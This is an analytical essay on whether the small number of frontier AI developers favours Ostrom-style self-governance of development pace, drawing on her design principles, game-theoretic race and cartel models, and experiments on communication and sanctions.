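# Whether the small number of frontier AI developers favors self-organized governance of the kind Elinor Ostrom studied

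## What Ostrom studied and what AI developers would have to govern

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people who share a natural resource keep from ruining it. When she began, most scholars in the field thought that either a government should police the resource or private owners should divide it up. Ostrom collected cases of fishers, herders and irrigators who had done neither. They wrote their own rules, watched one another and punished offenders, in some places for centuries. She received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009 for her work on such arrangements, which are usually called self-organized governance. The people bound by the rules also make, monitor and enforce them, with or without some support from a state.

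Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists six signatories of a White House accord on AI, including most of the well-known frontier developers. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Perhaps half a dozen companies can limit their race to develop AI without outside enforcement, as villagers can limit grazing.

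The commons Ostrom studied look quite different from what AI developers would have to govern. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Swiss and Japanese mountain villages where families live side by side, farm the same plots year after year and expect their grandchildren to inherit them. The villagers work on the common land in teams, so they can monitor their neighbors without extra effort, and everyone can see when someone sends an extra cow up to the meadow.

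Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, also announced some restraint when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the first large stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post from Tech Trenches, replied that outsiders had not seen the original date and will not see when training starts. The post concedes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Still, a rival deciding whether to wait too has only Anthropic's word for the dates. Amodei wants a law that would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, which would make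 rivals less reliant on the company's word.

### Common-pool resources and public goods

A common-pool resource is one where excluding users is costly and one user's take leaves less for the others. Ostrom distinguishes the resource system, which is a stock, from the units that people take from it, which are a flow. For example, a fishing ground is a system and the tons of fish caught there are units, as are the cubic meters of water drawn from a groundwater basin. A renewable stock lasts as long as average withdrawals do not exceed average replenishment. Her examples also include man-made resources such as bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, and the amount of waste a stream can absorb in a year.

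A public good is just as hard to fence off, but one person's use leaves as much as before for everybody else. A weather forecast does not wear out when more people listen to it. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, sorted goods by these two properties and treated both as matters of degree:

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
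|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater basins | Public goods: national defense, knowledge, weather forecasts |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theaters, private clubs |

People are tempted to leave it to others to provide public goods and maintain common-pool resources. But someone who helps maintain a fishery cares a great deal how many others fish there, and when, whereas contributors to a pure public good have no reason to care who else enjoys it.

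The effect of having few participants also depends on this distinction. Scholars argued for years over whether small groups provide collective benefits more readily than large ones. Ostrom credits the political scientist Russell Hardin with resolving most of the debate in 1982, when he argued that the effect of group size depends largely on whether the benefit is subtractable, meaning that a unit one person takes is no longer available to others. Determining how their small number affects AI developers therefore requires first identifying what they share.

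### The eight design principles

The rules in Ostrom's long-lived cases differed widely, so they could not explain why the institutions had lasted. She looked for underlying features and found seven in all of the cases, plus an eighth in the larger and more complex ones. She called these features design principles.

1. Boundaries are clear: everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. Limits on use fit local conditions and match the labor, materials or money that users owe.
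3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Sanctions are graduated: penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
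8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, rule-making, monitoring and enforcement take place in several nested layers.

Monitoring and sanctions surprised Ostrom most. Theorists had predicted that users would not bother with either, since the person who punishes bears the burden alone while everybody shares the benefit. Yet users did both, and the first fines were low. Part of her explanation is conditional cooperation: people keep to a rule only as long as enough others do. She compares such users with taxpayers, who mostly pay without being forced, but partly because they know that evaders face a penalty and therefore expect their neighbors to pay too. Even a user who catches nobody learns how many others are complying, which he needs to know to decide whether to keep complying himself. Checking also often takes little effort. For example, the farmer whose turn at the canal comes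 next is already there.

Ostrom chose these cases because they had endured. She called her list quite speculative and was not yet willing to claim that an institution must have all these features to last.

### The limits Ostrom set on her cases

On page 26 of the book, Ostrom compares her method to that of a biologist who picks a simple organism because it shows a process clearly, whether or not the organism is typical. She did not claim to have studied shared resources in general. She limited her study to small, renewable, scarce resources, each within one country and with 50 to 15,000 people who depended on it heavily for their income. The users also had to be able to do one another substantial harm. These users have strong reasons to organize. Ostrom admits that the effort to organize may be somewhat exaggerated in such settings, and says that this is why she wanted to study it there.

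Ostrom also excluded two kinds of situation, and for AI these exclusions matter more than group size. She left out situations in which users can do major harm to people outside the group, which rules out all one-sided pollution problems. She also left out situations in which a group can form a cartel and control enough of the market to affect the price.

Ostrom judges an institution by whether it keeps a resource productive for the people who use it. Their success is at worst harmless to everyone else if they cannot hurt outsiders or set prices, but a well-run commons may be bad for the public if they can do either.

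Herders who overgraze lose their own grass first, but most of the people who would suffer from the risks Amodei lists (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model) do not work for an AI company. The developers would suffer too, which gives them a real motive for care, but they would bear only a fraction of the harm. Rules that suited every developer could therefore still allow far more risk than the public would accept. Ostrom's third design principle, that most people affected by the rules can help change them, would also be harder to satisfy, because most of those people would be members of the public.

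A pacing agreement, in which AI developers jointly commit to limit how fast they advance capabilities, may resemble a cartel because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a better product. This might improve safety, but it might also let them keep charging for old models and avoid the expense of new ones. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that the public often gains when companies fail to cooperate, as when rivals undercut each other's prices, but that a race to the bottom on safety, like pollution, can hurt both the companies and the public. Developers who can hold one another to a slower pace can probably also keep one another from cutting prices.

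*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a formal model to compare racing labs with labs that follow the common pace that is best for them jointly. Gan warns that this common pace is not the social optimum, because the calculation leaves out losses outside the labs' stakes and the gains to consumers.

Ostrom excluded cases where outsiders are at risk or users have market power, so her book provides no evidence that self-governance succeeds or fails in them.

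### Which groups manage to change their rules

In chapter 6, Ostrom names six traits that make a group more likely to adopt better rules, starting from the case of a remote resource under a government that takes no interest in it. First, most users agree that they will come to harm without a new rule. Second, the proposed rule would affect most of them in similar ways. Third, they highly value continued use of the resource, or in economists' terms, they have low discount rates. Fourth, getting information, changing the rules and enforcing them take relatively little effort or money. Fifth, most users share norms of reciprocity and trust. Sixth, the group is "relatively small and stable".

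She ranks these traits roughly from most to least important and puts size last. She considers the other five more important than the number of people, despite the attention that numbers had received. An argument based only on how few AI developers there are therefore relies on the trait she considered least important, and on only half of it, since she specified a group that is both small and stable.

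A supportive government can make up for some missing traits. The groundwater pumpers around Los Angeles were numerous and had conflicting interests and fairly high discount rates, but they succeeded anyway. Ostrom strongly doubts they would have succeeded without the public agencies that supplied geological data and the courts that gave their settlements legal standing.

Thirteen years later Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, gave five conditions that make a commons easier to govern:

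- people can monitor the resource and its use, and verify what they learn, at relatively low cost;
- the resource, the user population, technology, and economic and social conditions change at a moderate rate;
- users meet face to face often and have dense social networks;
- keeping outsiders away from the resource is fairly cheap;
- users support effective monitoring and enforcement.

Group size is not one of the five conditions, though a small group presumably finds it easier to hold meetings. The article adds that few settings satisfy all five, and much of it concerns what to do when conditions are missing, so the absence of one need not prevent successful governance. For AI, the first condition to worry about is the rate of change. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's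 ability to understand or control the systems.

### What others have treated as an AI commons

Most recent writing that applies Ostrom's work to AI does not focus on restraint among developers. The fullest account, Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes five layers that people might hold in common: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. It then assesses the institutions in each layer against Ostrom's eight principles. These institutions are data trusts and cooperatives, publicly funded computing centers, and groups that build a model together and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces). The earlier applications it cites deal mainly with data. Their shared concern is how to pool a useful resource, maintain it, and stop free-riders or large firms from exploiting it.

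Harré's *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies Ostrom's principles within a company, to keep employees and AI agents working toward the company's goals. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* applies them to bodies that would oversee the use of AI in their own field, such as oncologists in cancer medicine. The essay says that no number of nested institutions will undo the concentration of the most powerful models in a few labs, and that thresholds for dangerous capabilities need some coordination by states. An older review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum comes closer to the question of restraint. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the review treats AI races as collective action problems and lists community self-organization as a possible answer, alongside government regulation and private markets.

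One argument links open models to restraint. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace that is best for them jointly, because no lab can get ahead and each bears all the hazard its own research adds. But real releases are late and incomplete, as Gan acknowledges, and foreign rivals read them too.

Developers contribute to a pool of data, but a rule of restraint has to protect something they are using up, and it is less obvious what that is.

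### What restraint would protect

Public tolerance of the AI industry fits the definition of a common-pool resource fairly well. One developer's recklessness leaves less goodwill for the rest, because a bad failure at one company can bring distrust and regulation on all of them. No developer can exclude a rival from the industry's shared reputation. Tolerance also recovers after some years without a serious failure, as a meadow recovers from grazing. The developers themselves bear the loss through stricter rules and lost customers, so they have a reason to police one another.

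However, protecting the public's tolerance of AI does not always make AI safer. A company can preserve goodwill by hiding an accident, and harm that nobody traces back to AI does not reduce that goodwill. Ostrom also studied only scarce resources, and it is unclear whether tolerance is scarce at present. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, says that the public does not tolerate airline crashes but does tolerate significant AI failures. If he is right, tolerance is still plentiful, and people who share a plentiful resource seldom write rules to protect it.

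A margin of safety before a grave accident is a shared resource closer to what people fear losing. Suppose the world can take a certain amount of risk before such an accident happens. Every developer that trains or releases a poorly understood system then uses up some of the same margin. The nearest of Ostrom's examples is a stream that absorbs waste, where each discharge may be small but the total does the damage. But the margin is subtractable only in a weak sense, because risks add up but one developer's risk-taking doesn't prevent another from taking just as much risk. On a crowded pasture, the shortage of grass slows the herders down, whereas a shrinking margin of safety doesn't slow developers until the accident happens.

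Ostrom expects users to accept limits when they have clear signs that the resource is getting worse. She cites research suggesting that herders who milk their animals every day notice poor grazing sooner than herders who raise them for meat. AI developers can observe incidents and near misses, but they have no comparable daily measure of how much safety margin is left.

The most serious difficulty is who would bear the loss. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds, which is a third if there are three equal labs. The labs therefore take too little care even for their own collective interest. The model gives people outside the labs no stake, though in reality they would bear most of the loss. Reducing the margin of safety would therefore cause the kind of external harm that Ostrom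 left out.

The remaining candidate for a shared resource is time for safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the concern in OpenAI's Charter about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and in their statement of July 2026 the employees ask for "the option to buy time". The stock is the months left before someone builds a system that nobody knows how to make safe. A developer that speeds up can bring that date closer for everyone. But while every boat's catch depletes a fishery, the fastest developer sets this date, so a slower one that speeds up takes little time from the others unless it frightens the leader into going faster.

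The safety findings that researchers publish during those months are a public good. One developer can use a finding without leaving less of it for the others, whereas the months run out as developers use them. The danger with findings is that everyone waits for someone else to pay for the research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this free-riding and the underinvestment in safety that results.

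Gan puts a figure on a month. In the model the hazard of catastrophe at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the capability of the lab's best model and $\dot F$ the speed at which capability grows. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, $k(F)\,\dot F$ is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge builds up with time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with a larger $S$, at the price of spending more months at each level. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. At racing speed, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, out of a total of 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three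 racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch it to 69.

These inputs are illustrative, and several are judgments that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A month of delay is valuable to the extent that safety research makes good use of it, and its value can be negative. If all the danger came from having models in use, at a rate that did not rise with capability, and none came from training stronger ones, delay would only prolong exposure to that danger.

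Rules about time are more practical to write than rules about a margin of safety. Herders limit the number of cows because nobody can count the grass, and developers could similarly agree on dates and waiting periods. Anthropic is trying out a small rule of this type, which so far binds only Anthropic. Mynavi News reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make the next generation more capable.

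But Ostrom studied only renewable resources, and lost months cannot be recovered. Graduated sanctions probably depend on renewability more than they seem to. A village can let a first offender off with a small fine because the meadow will recover from one extra cow. A developer that breaks a pacing rule once, at the wrong moment, may use up the time permanently, and most of the people harmed would never have been party to the rule.

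## What game theory says about small numbers

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known argument that small groups cooperate more easily. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he pointed out that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each benefits from the result whether or not they contribute. In a small group, each member gets a larger share of the benefit, so one member may gain enough to justify providing it alone. Small groups are also easier to organize, and their members notice when somebody stops contributing.

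The standard objection is Hardin's, that the effect of group size depends on the good. Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop. If it is worth $36 million in total and the firms have to divide that value among themselves, each of three firms gets $12 million and would pay for the method alone, while each of ten firms gets $3.6 million and would not. But if the method is worth $12 million to every firm, however many there are, any one of them would pay for it alone. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued in 1988 that large groups even have an advantage with goods like this, because they are more likely to include somebody rich or keen enough to pay. Cost sharing also matters, because ten firms that split the bill equally owe only $1 million each, if they can get everyone to pay.

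Published safety research is a public good of this kind, so Olson's argument gives little reason to prefer a small number of developers for producing it. Restraint is harder because a single fast developer can undo it, so a pacing agreement needs nearly every developer to join. Olson noticed the same problem in markets where firms hold back output to keep prices up. Almost every firm has to take part, which gives a holdout great bargaining power.

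### A rule among equal firms

A developer that has agreed to hold back can change its mind at any time. Whether it does depends on what it gains before the others notice and what it loses afterwards. Economists study this with repeated games, in which the same players meet period after period. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose $n$ equal firms keep a rule and share a total profit of 1 each period. A firm that breaks the rule takes the whole profit until the others find out, after a detection lag of $L$ periods. The rule then collapses and nobody earns anything. Each firm has a discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next period's profit relative to this one's.

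A firm that keeps the rule earns $1/n$ forever, which is worth

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{1}{n(1-\delta)}.$$

A firm that breaks it earns 1 for $L$ periods and then nothing, which is worth

$$1+\delta+\dots+\delta^{L-1}=\frac{1-\delta^L}{1-\delta}.$$

Keeping the rule pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. The factor $1-\delta$ cancels, which leaves

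$$\delta^L \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

The left side is today's value of a dollar received when the other firms discover the breach. For the agreement to hold, each firm must value that dollar at 67 cents or more if there are three firms, and at 90 cents or more if there are ten. The threshold rises because a firm that gets only a tenth of the profit has more to gain by taking all of it.

| Equal firms | Lowest $\delta$ that works if discovery takes 1 period | Lowest $\delta$ that works if discovery takes 4 periods | Longest lag that works if $\delta=0.95$ |
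|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 13 periods |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.904 | 7 periods |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.955 | 3 periods |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.974 | 2 periods |

To keep the rule, three firms that discover breaches after four periods need about as much patience (a discount factor of at least 0.904) as ten firms that discover them after one (at least 0.900). Secrecy can therefore cancel the advantage of having few firms. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a lag of four periods, at most five firms can keep the rule, so whether a group of about half a dozen developers can keep it could depend on who counts as a frontier developer.

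Restraint also depends on firms expecting future profits that they could lose. If in each period there is a chance $h$ that the game ends for everyone, for example because a government takes over the labs, firms discount the next period's profit by $\delta(1-h)$ instead of $\delta$. With $\delta=0.95$, three firms and a lag of four periods, restraint fails once $h$ passes about 4.9 percent. If a period is three months, that is roughly an 18 percent chance that the game ends within a year. If the three firms discovered breaches after one period, restraint could survive an $h$ of almost 30 percent. People who expect AI to transform the industry within a few years should therefore care even more about fast detection than people who expect decades of ordinary competition.

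I should not matter in this calculation whether the firms keep the rule, because $h$ is the same either way.

 

But developers would adopt a pacing agreement to make a catastrophe less likely. A firm that knows its own breach would raise the risk has another reason to comply, which this simple game leaves out.

The condition also shows only that restraint can last. Everyone racing forever is an equilibrium of the same game, because no firm gains by changing course alone. The example also uses the harshest possible punishment, the permanent loss of all profit. With small first fines like those in Ostrom's cases, the firms would need more patience than the table shows.

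### Unequal shares, lasting leads and newcomers

Real developers have unequal shares of the profit, so we can't predict much about their cooperation from their number alone. If a firm's share is $s$ instead of $1/n$, its condition becomes $\delta^L \ge 1-s$, and the firm with the smallest share is the first to defect. Three firms that split the market 60, 30 and 10 percent need as much patience as ten equal firms, because the smallest also gets a tenth of the profit.

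The game also assumes that the others can take away everything a breach has won. Suppose instead that the firm that broke the rule keeps a fraction $k$ of the total profit forever after discovery, because its lead lasts. The condition becomes

$$\delta^L \ge \frac{1-1/n}{1-k}.$$

With three firms and a lag of four periods, a lasting lead worth a fifth of the profit ($k=0.2$) raises the lowest workable discount factor from 0.904 to 0.955. Once $k$ reaches one third, even a very patient firm has no reason to comply, because it would keep at least as much by cheating. With ten firms, this happens when the lead is worth only a tenth of the profit. Having few firms therefore makes compliance easier to sustain, but only if the lead gained by cheating is modest.

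I think this variant fits AI better than the original game, which resembles a price cartel.

A firm that secretly cuts its prices earns money while the secret lasts, whereas a developer that secretly trains a stronger model earns little until it releases the model. By then, the developer's gain is mostly its lead over rivals, who may never catch up if the model also speeds up research on its successor.

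A newcomer outside the rule can also undermine restraint by reducing the profit that members share. Suppose the newcomer takes a fraction $x$ of the total profit, and a member who broke the rule could capture the entire profit, including the newcomer's share. Members then share only $1-x$, and the condition becomes $\delta^L \ge 1-(1-x)/n$. With three members, a discount factor of 0.95 and a lag of four periods, restraint fails once the newcomer has more than about 44 percent of the profit. It may fail earlier if members expect the newcomer to keep growing. Members also have no good way to punish the newcomer, because the only penalty in this game is to start racing, which ends the restraint they wanted to protect.

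### Races without punishment

Most models that vary the number of AI developers leave out repeated play, so each developer chooses once how careful to be and cannot respond to what the others do. These models therefore measure how strongly developers are tempted to race, but provide little evidence about whether they could keep a rule.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity, the degree to which the team minds losing. When $\mu$ is high, capability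 matters more than cutting corners on safety.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. The lower safety level does harm only if the team wins, which happens one time in $n$. Setting the gain $\varepsilon se/\mu$ equal to the loss $\varepsilon/n$ gives $s=\mu/(en)$, so the risk of disaster is

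$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as $\mu$ is below $en$. With $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. In a crowded race, each team expects that somebody else will win, so its own carelessness seems to cost it little.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. The average gap between the top two of $n$ teams is $\mu/(n+1)$, so it shrinks as teams are added. With the same values, the risk of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Because the risk depends on this gap, two evenly matched teams can be more dangerous than ten with a clear leader.

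When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With $e=0.5$ and $\mu=5$, the paper's formula gives a risk of 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. With $\mu=1$, where carelessness matters more, the risk rises from 56 percent for two teams to 72 percent for five.

Information about rivals can make this race more dangerous, even though slow detection ruins restraint in the repeated game. Teams in the race learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, whereas firms in the repeated game learn whether a rival has kept a rule and can still react. An auditor who reported only whether each developer had complied would help enforce the rule without revealing how close the race is. This is difficult if the rule limits capability, because reporting a breach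 also reveals that a rival is ahead.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race that lasts for many rounds. Safe teams pay a cost in each round and advance at speed 1. Unsafe teams pay nothing and advance at a higher speed $v$, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns more. In a short race, where the final prize dwarfs earnings along the way, the teams are jointly better off being safe if the probability of a setback exceeds $1-1/v$. This does not depend on the number of teams. But copying leads them to safety only if the probability exceeds

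$$1-\frac{1}{nH_n v},\qquad H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n.$$

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, safety is better for the group when the risk is above 33 percent. But two teams adopt safety only when the risk is above 78 percent, three above 88 percent and five above 94 percent. The gap widens because a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that cuts corners, and that team wins.

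Conditional cooperation does not help in the short race. Han and colleagues include teams that start out safe and turn unsafe after seeing a rival cut corners, but the thresholds stay the same because such a team has lost the prize by the time it reacts. Long races are different because teams then depend on what they earn in each round. If nobody outside the race catches unsafe teams, the paper's formulas imply that imitation favors conditional safety over always cutting corners once the setback risk exceeds the cost of safety divided by the value of the market per round. This condition does not depend on the number of teams.

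The connections between developers may matter as well. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modeled the same race on networks and found much less unsafe behavior when a few players had far more connections than the rest. Their populations had at least 100 players, though, so the result may not apply to half a dozen companies.

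*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) comes closest to Olson. It models a population of 100 divided into groups of 1 to 20 members. Each member can give something up to follow an ethical norm. If too few do, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. People then copy those who do better. Cooperation spreads more easily when groups are small, members have to give up little, and people believe that failure would be likely and serious.

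In this model, one member's choice is more likely to decide the outcome in a small group. Suppose success requires at least half of the group to contribute, and half of the population contributes. One member's contribution then has a 50 percent chance of being decisive in a group of three and about an 18 percent chance in a group of 20. Contributing is therefore worthwhile in the small group if the expected loss from failure is more than twice the contribution, and in the large group only if it is more than five or six times the contribution.

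However, a group in this model resembles a university department or research lab, and its members are researchers. The result favors many small groups over one large one, which is different from favoring an industry with few companies. The model also has no punishment, and each group bears the consequences of its own failure, whereas a catastrophe at one AI company would hurt the others and the public.

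### How much the number of labs matters

Gan gives the most detailed recent treatment of the number of developers. A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. For $n$ labs, the amount it requires is

$$nr+\kappa(n-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The first term grows with $n$ because each lab counts a smaller part of the danger it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In the baseline, a month of delay has to lower the cumulative hazard by 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0025.

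Two labs then use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research and take almost 28 months to get through the dangerous period. Three labs use 50 percent and take 18 months. Four or five labs use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months. The table compares the resulting risk with the risk in the older models, using $\mu=e=1$ for Armstrong and colleagues' race and a speed of 1.5 for Han and colleagues' race.

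| Developers | Disaster risk, capabilities unknown (Armstrong and colleagues) | Disaster risk, capabilities public (Armstrong and colleagues) | Setback risk needed before teams choose safety (Han and colleagues) | Catastrophe risk (Gan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 78% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 94% | 81% |

Changing the number of developers has an effect in the same direction in every model, and the effect is largest between two developers and three. The absolute levels are much less informative. Gan fitted the three-lab case to the AI Futures Project's scenario, so only the changes relative to that case are results of the model.

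The direction of the effect depends on how much danger an additional lab adds. Gan's baseline assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab adds its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows beyond three. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, but the paper does not prove that it always must. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

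The size of the prize for winning can matter as much as the number of competitors. If finishing early improves a lab's odds only half as much as in Gan's baseline, three labs face a catastrophe risk of 49 percent, slightly less than two labs face in the baseline. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a similar conclusion by adding a pledge to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Firms promise to donate part of any enormous profit, which makes losing less painful and lowers the effective enmity. Suppose there are five firms, $\mu=e=1$, all firms know one another's capabilities, and each pledges half of the prize to causes it likes fairly well (it minds the donation a fifth as much as a disaster). Their formulas then show the pledge lowering the risk from 83 percent to about 70, below the risk for three firms without a pledge.

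In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, while keeping three labs under a common rule that all three follow lowers it to 6 percent. But each lab would gain by breaking that rule. The labs in the model also choose one research speed for the whole race, so they cannot threaten to speed up if a rival cheats. The model therefore doesn't show whether a small group could keep such a rule.

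### Two firms that can watch each other

Most models that let developers react to one another have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its two-player setup as a limitation, since private companies and smaller states may also take part in the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to larger groups, but does so in an experiment where language models are the players.

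*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm goes above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Pacing means staying level with the threshold.

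If the danger above the threshold is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because the growth they give up is worth more to them than the safety they gain. At intermediate danger, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Both firms may prefer to pace, but a leader that slows down while its rival is determined to race just loses its lead. If the danger is high enough, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. Faster safety research and more patient firms also make pacing easier to sustain.

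Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in this model, whereas a higher $h$ discouraged it in the simple repeated game, because firms here can avoid the disaster by holding back. They also know how large the danger is. Developers who thought it was small would race even if it were large, which fits LaCroix and Mohseni's finding that cooperation depends on the risk people perceive.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden, and earn nothing, until it deploys them after a fixed lag. At low danger, pacing fails at any lag, and at high danger it can last at any lag. At intermediate danger, it lasts only if the lag is below a cutoff, because a longer lag lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. The cutoff can be sensitive to the danger. In an example with a constant hazard above the threshold and payoff values the paper uses elsewhere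 ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $r=3$, $g=0.5$), raising the hazard from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles the longest lag at which pacing can last.

In two other recent models, restraint also depends on how quickly each player learns what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms may each keep going, hoping the other will stop first. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped reduces what each firm gains by holding out and limits how far the two can go past the point where both should have stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how much monitoring an agreement between two countries needs. If inspectors detect a breach at rate $m$ and have a window of length $w$ in which discovery still helps, they miss it with probability $e^{-mw}$. Suppose getting away with a breach gains a country three times as much, relative to an open race, as mutual compliance does. For the agreement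 to hold, the chance of missing the breach must then be no more than one third, so $mw$ must be at least 1.1. If faster progress halves the window, inspectors must detect breaches at twice the rate.

Mutual monitoring also takes more work as the number of developers grows. If each developer checks all the others, three developers need 6 checks, six need 30 and ten need 90. A shared auditor would need only one check per developer, so having few developers saves less labor if they are willing to trust the same auditor.

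## Laboratory experiments on group size, communication and racing

Game theory predicts what players would do if they calculated correctly and cared only about their own payoffs. People often do neither, so economists pay volunteers to play the games and observe their choices. Ostrom ran such experiments alongside her field research because in a laboratory she could change one condition, such as whether people may talk, and keep the rest the same.

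### Talking and punishing

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people keep promises that no outside authority enforces. Eight people at a time shared a pool over many rounds. In each round they divided their tokens between a private account, which paid 5 cents per token, and the pool. The pool's total payout rose with the first tokens and then fell, much as a fishery yields less once too many boats work it. If the group put $X$ tokens into the pool, its joint gain over the private account, in cents, was

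$$18X-\frac{X^2}{4}.$$

This gain peaks at 324 cents when $X$ is 36. Players who each consider only their own earnings put in 8 tokens apiece, or 64 in total. The gain is then 128 cents, about 40 percent of the maximum.

Groups whose members held 25 tokens each and could not talk did even worse. They overfilled the pool, pulled back when returns dropped, and then overfilled it again. The experimenters let some other groups talk face to face, once or repeatedly, and let players in others pay a fee to fine someone. Still other groups talked once and then decided for themselves whether to have fines.

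| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then reject fines | 56% | 56% |
| Talk once, then adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Talk helped even though anyone could break a promise and keep the profit, a result that Ostrom described in her Nobel lecture as contrary to game-theoretical predictions. When players could use fines but not talk, they fined so often that they destroyed nearly all the gain. In groups that had agreed on a plan and adopted fines, the fines cost only 3 points because there were few breaches to punish. These results come from a handful of groups, and those that adopted fines may have been more determined to cooperate from the start.

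How much a person could gain by breaking the agreement also mattered. Groups whose members held only 10 tokens each came close to the full gain through communication alone. With 25 tokens, one person who broke the agreement could take more and do more damage. A developer with enough computing power to pull far ahead is more like the 25-token player.

Ostrom later helped test the same tools in a more lifelike setting. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a virtual world in which participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. Fines alone did not raise the total harvest, but groups that could talk harvested more, with or without fines.

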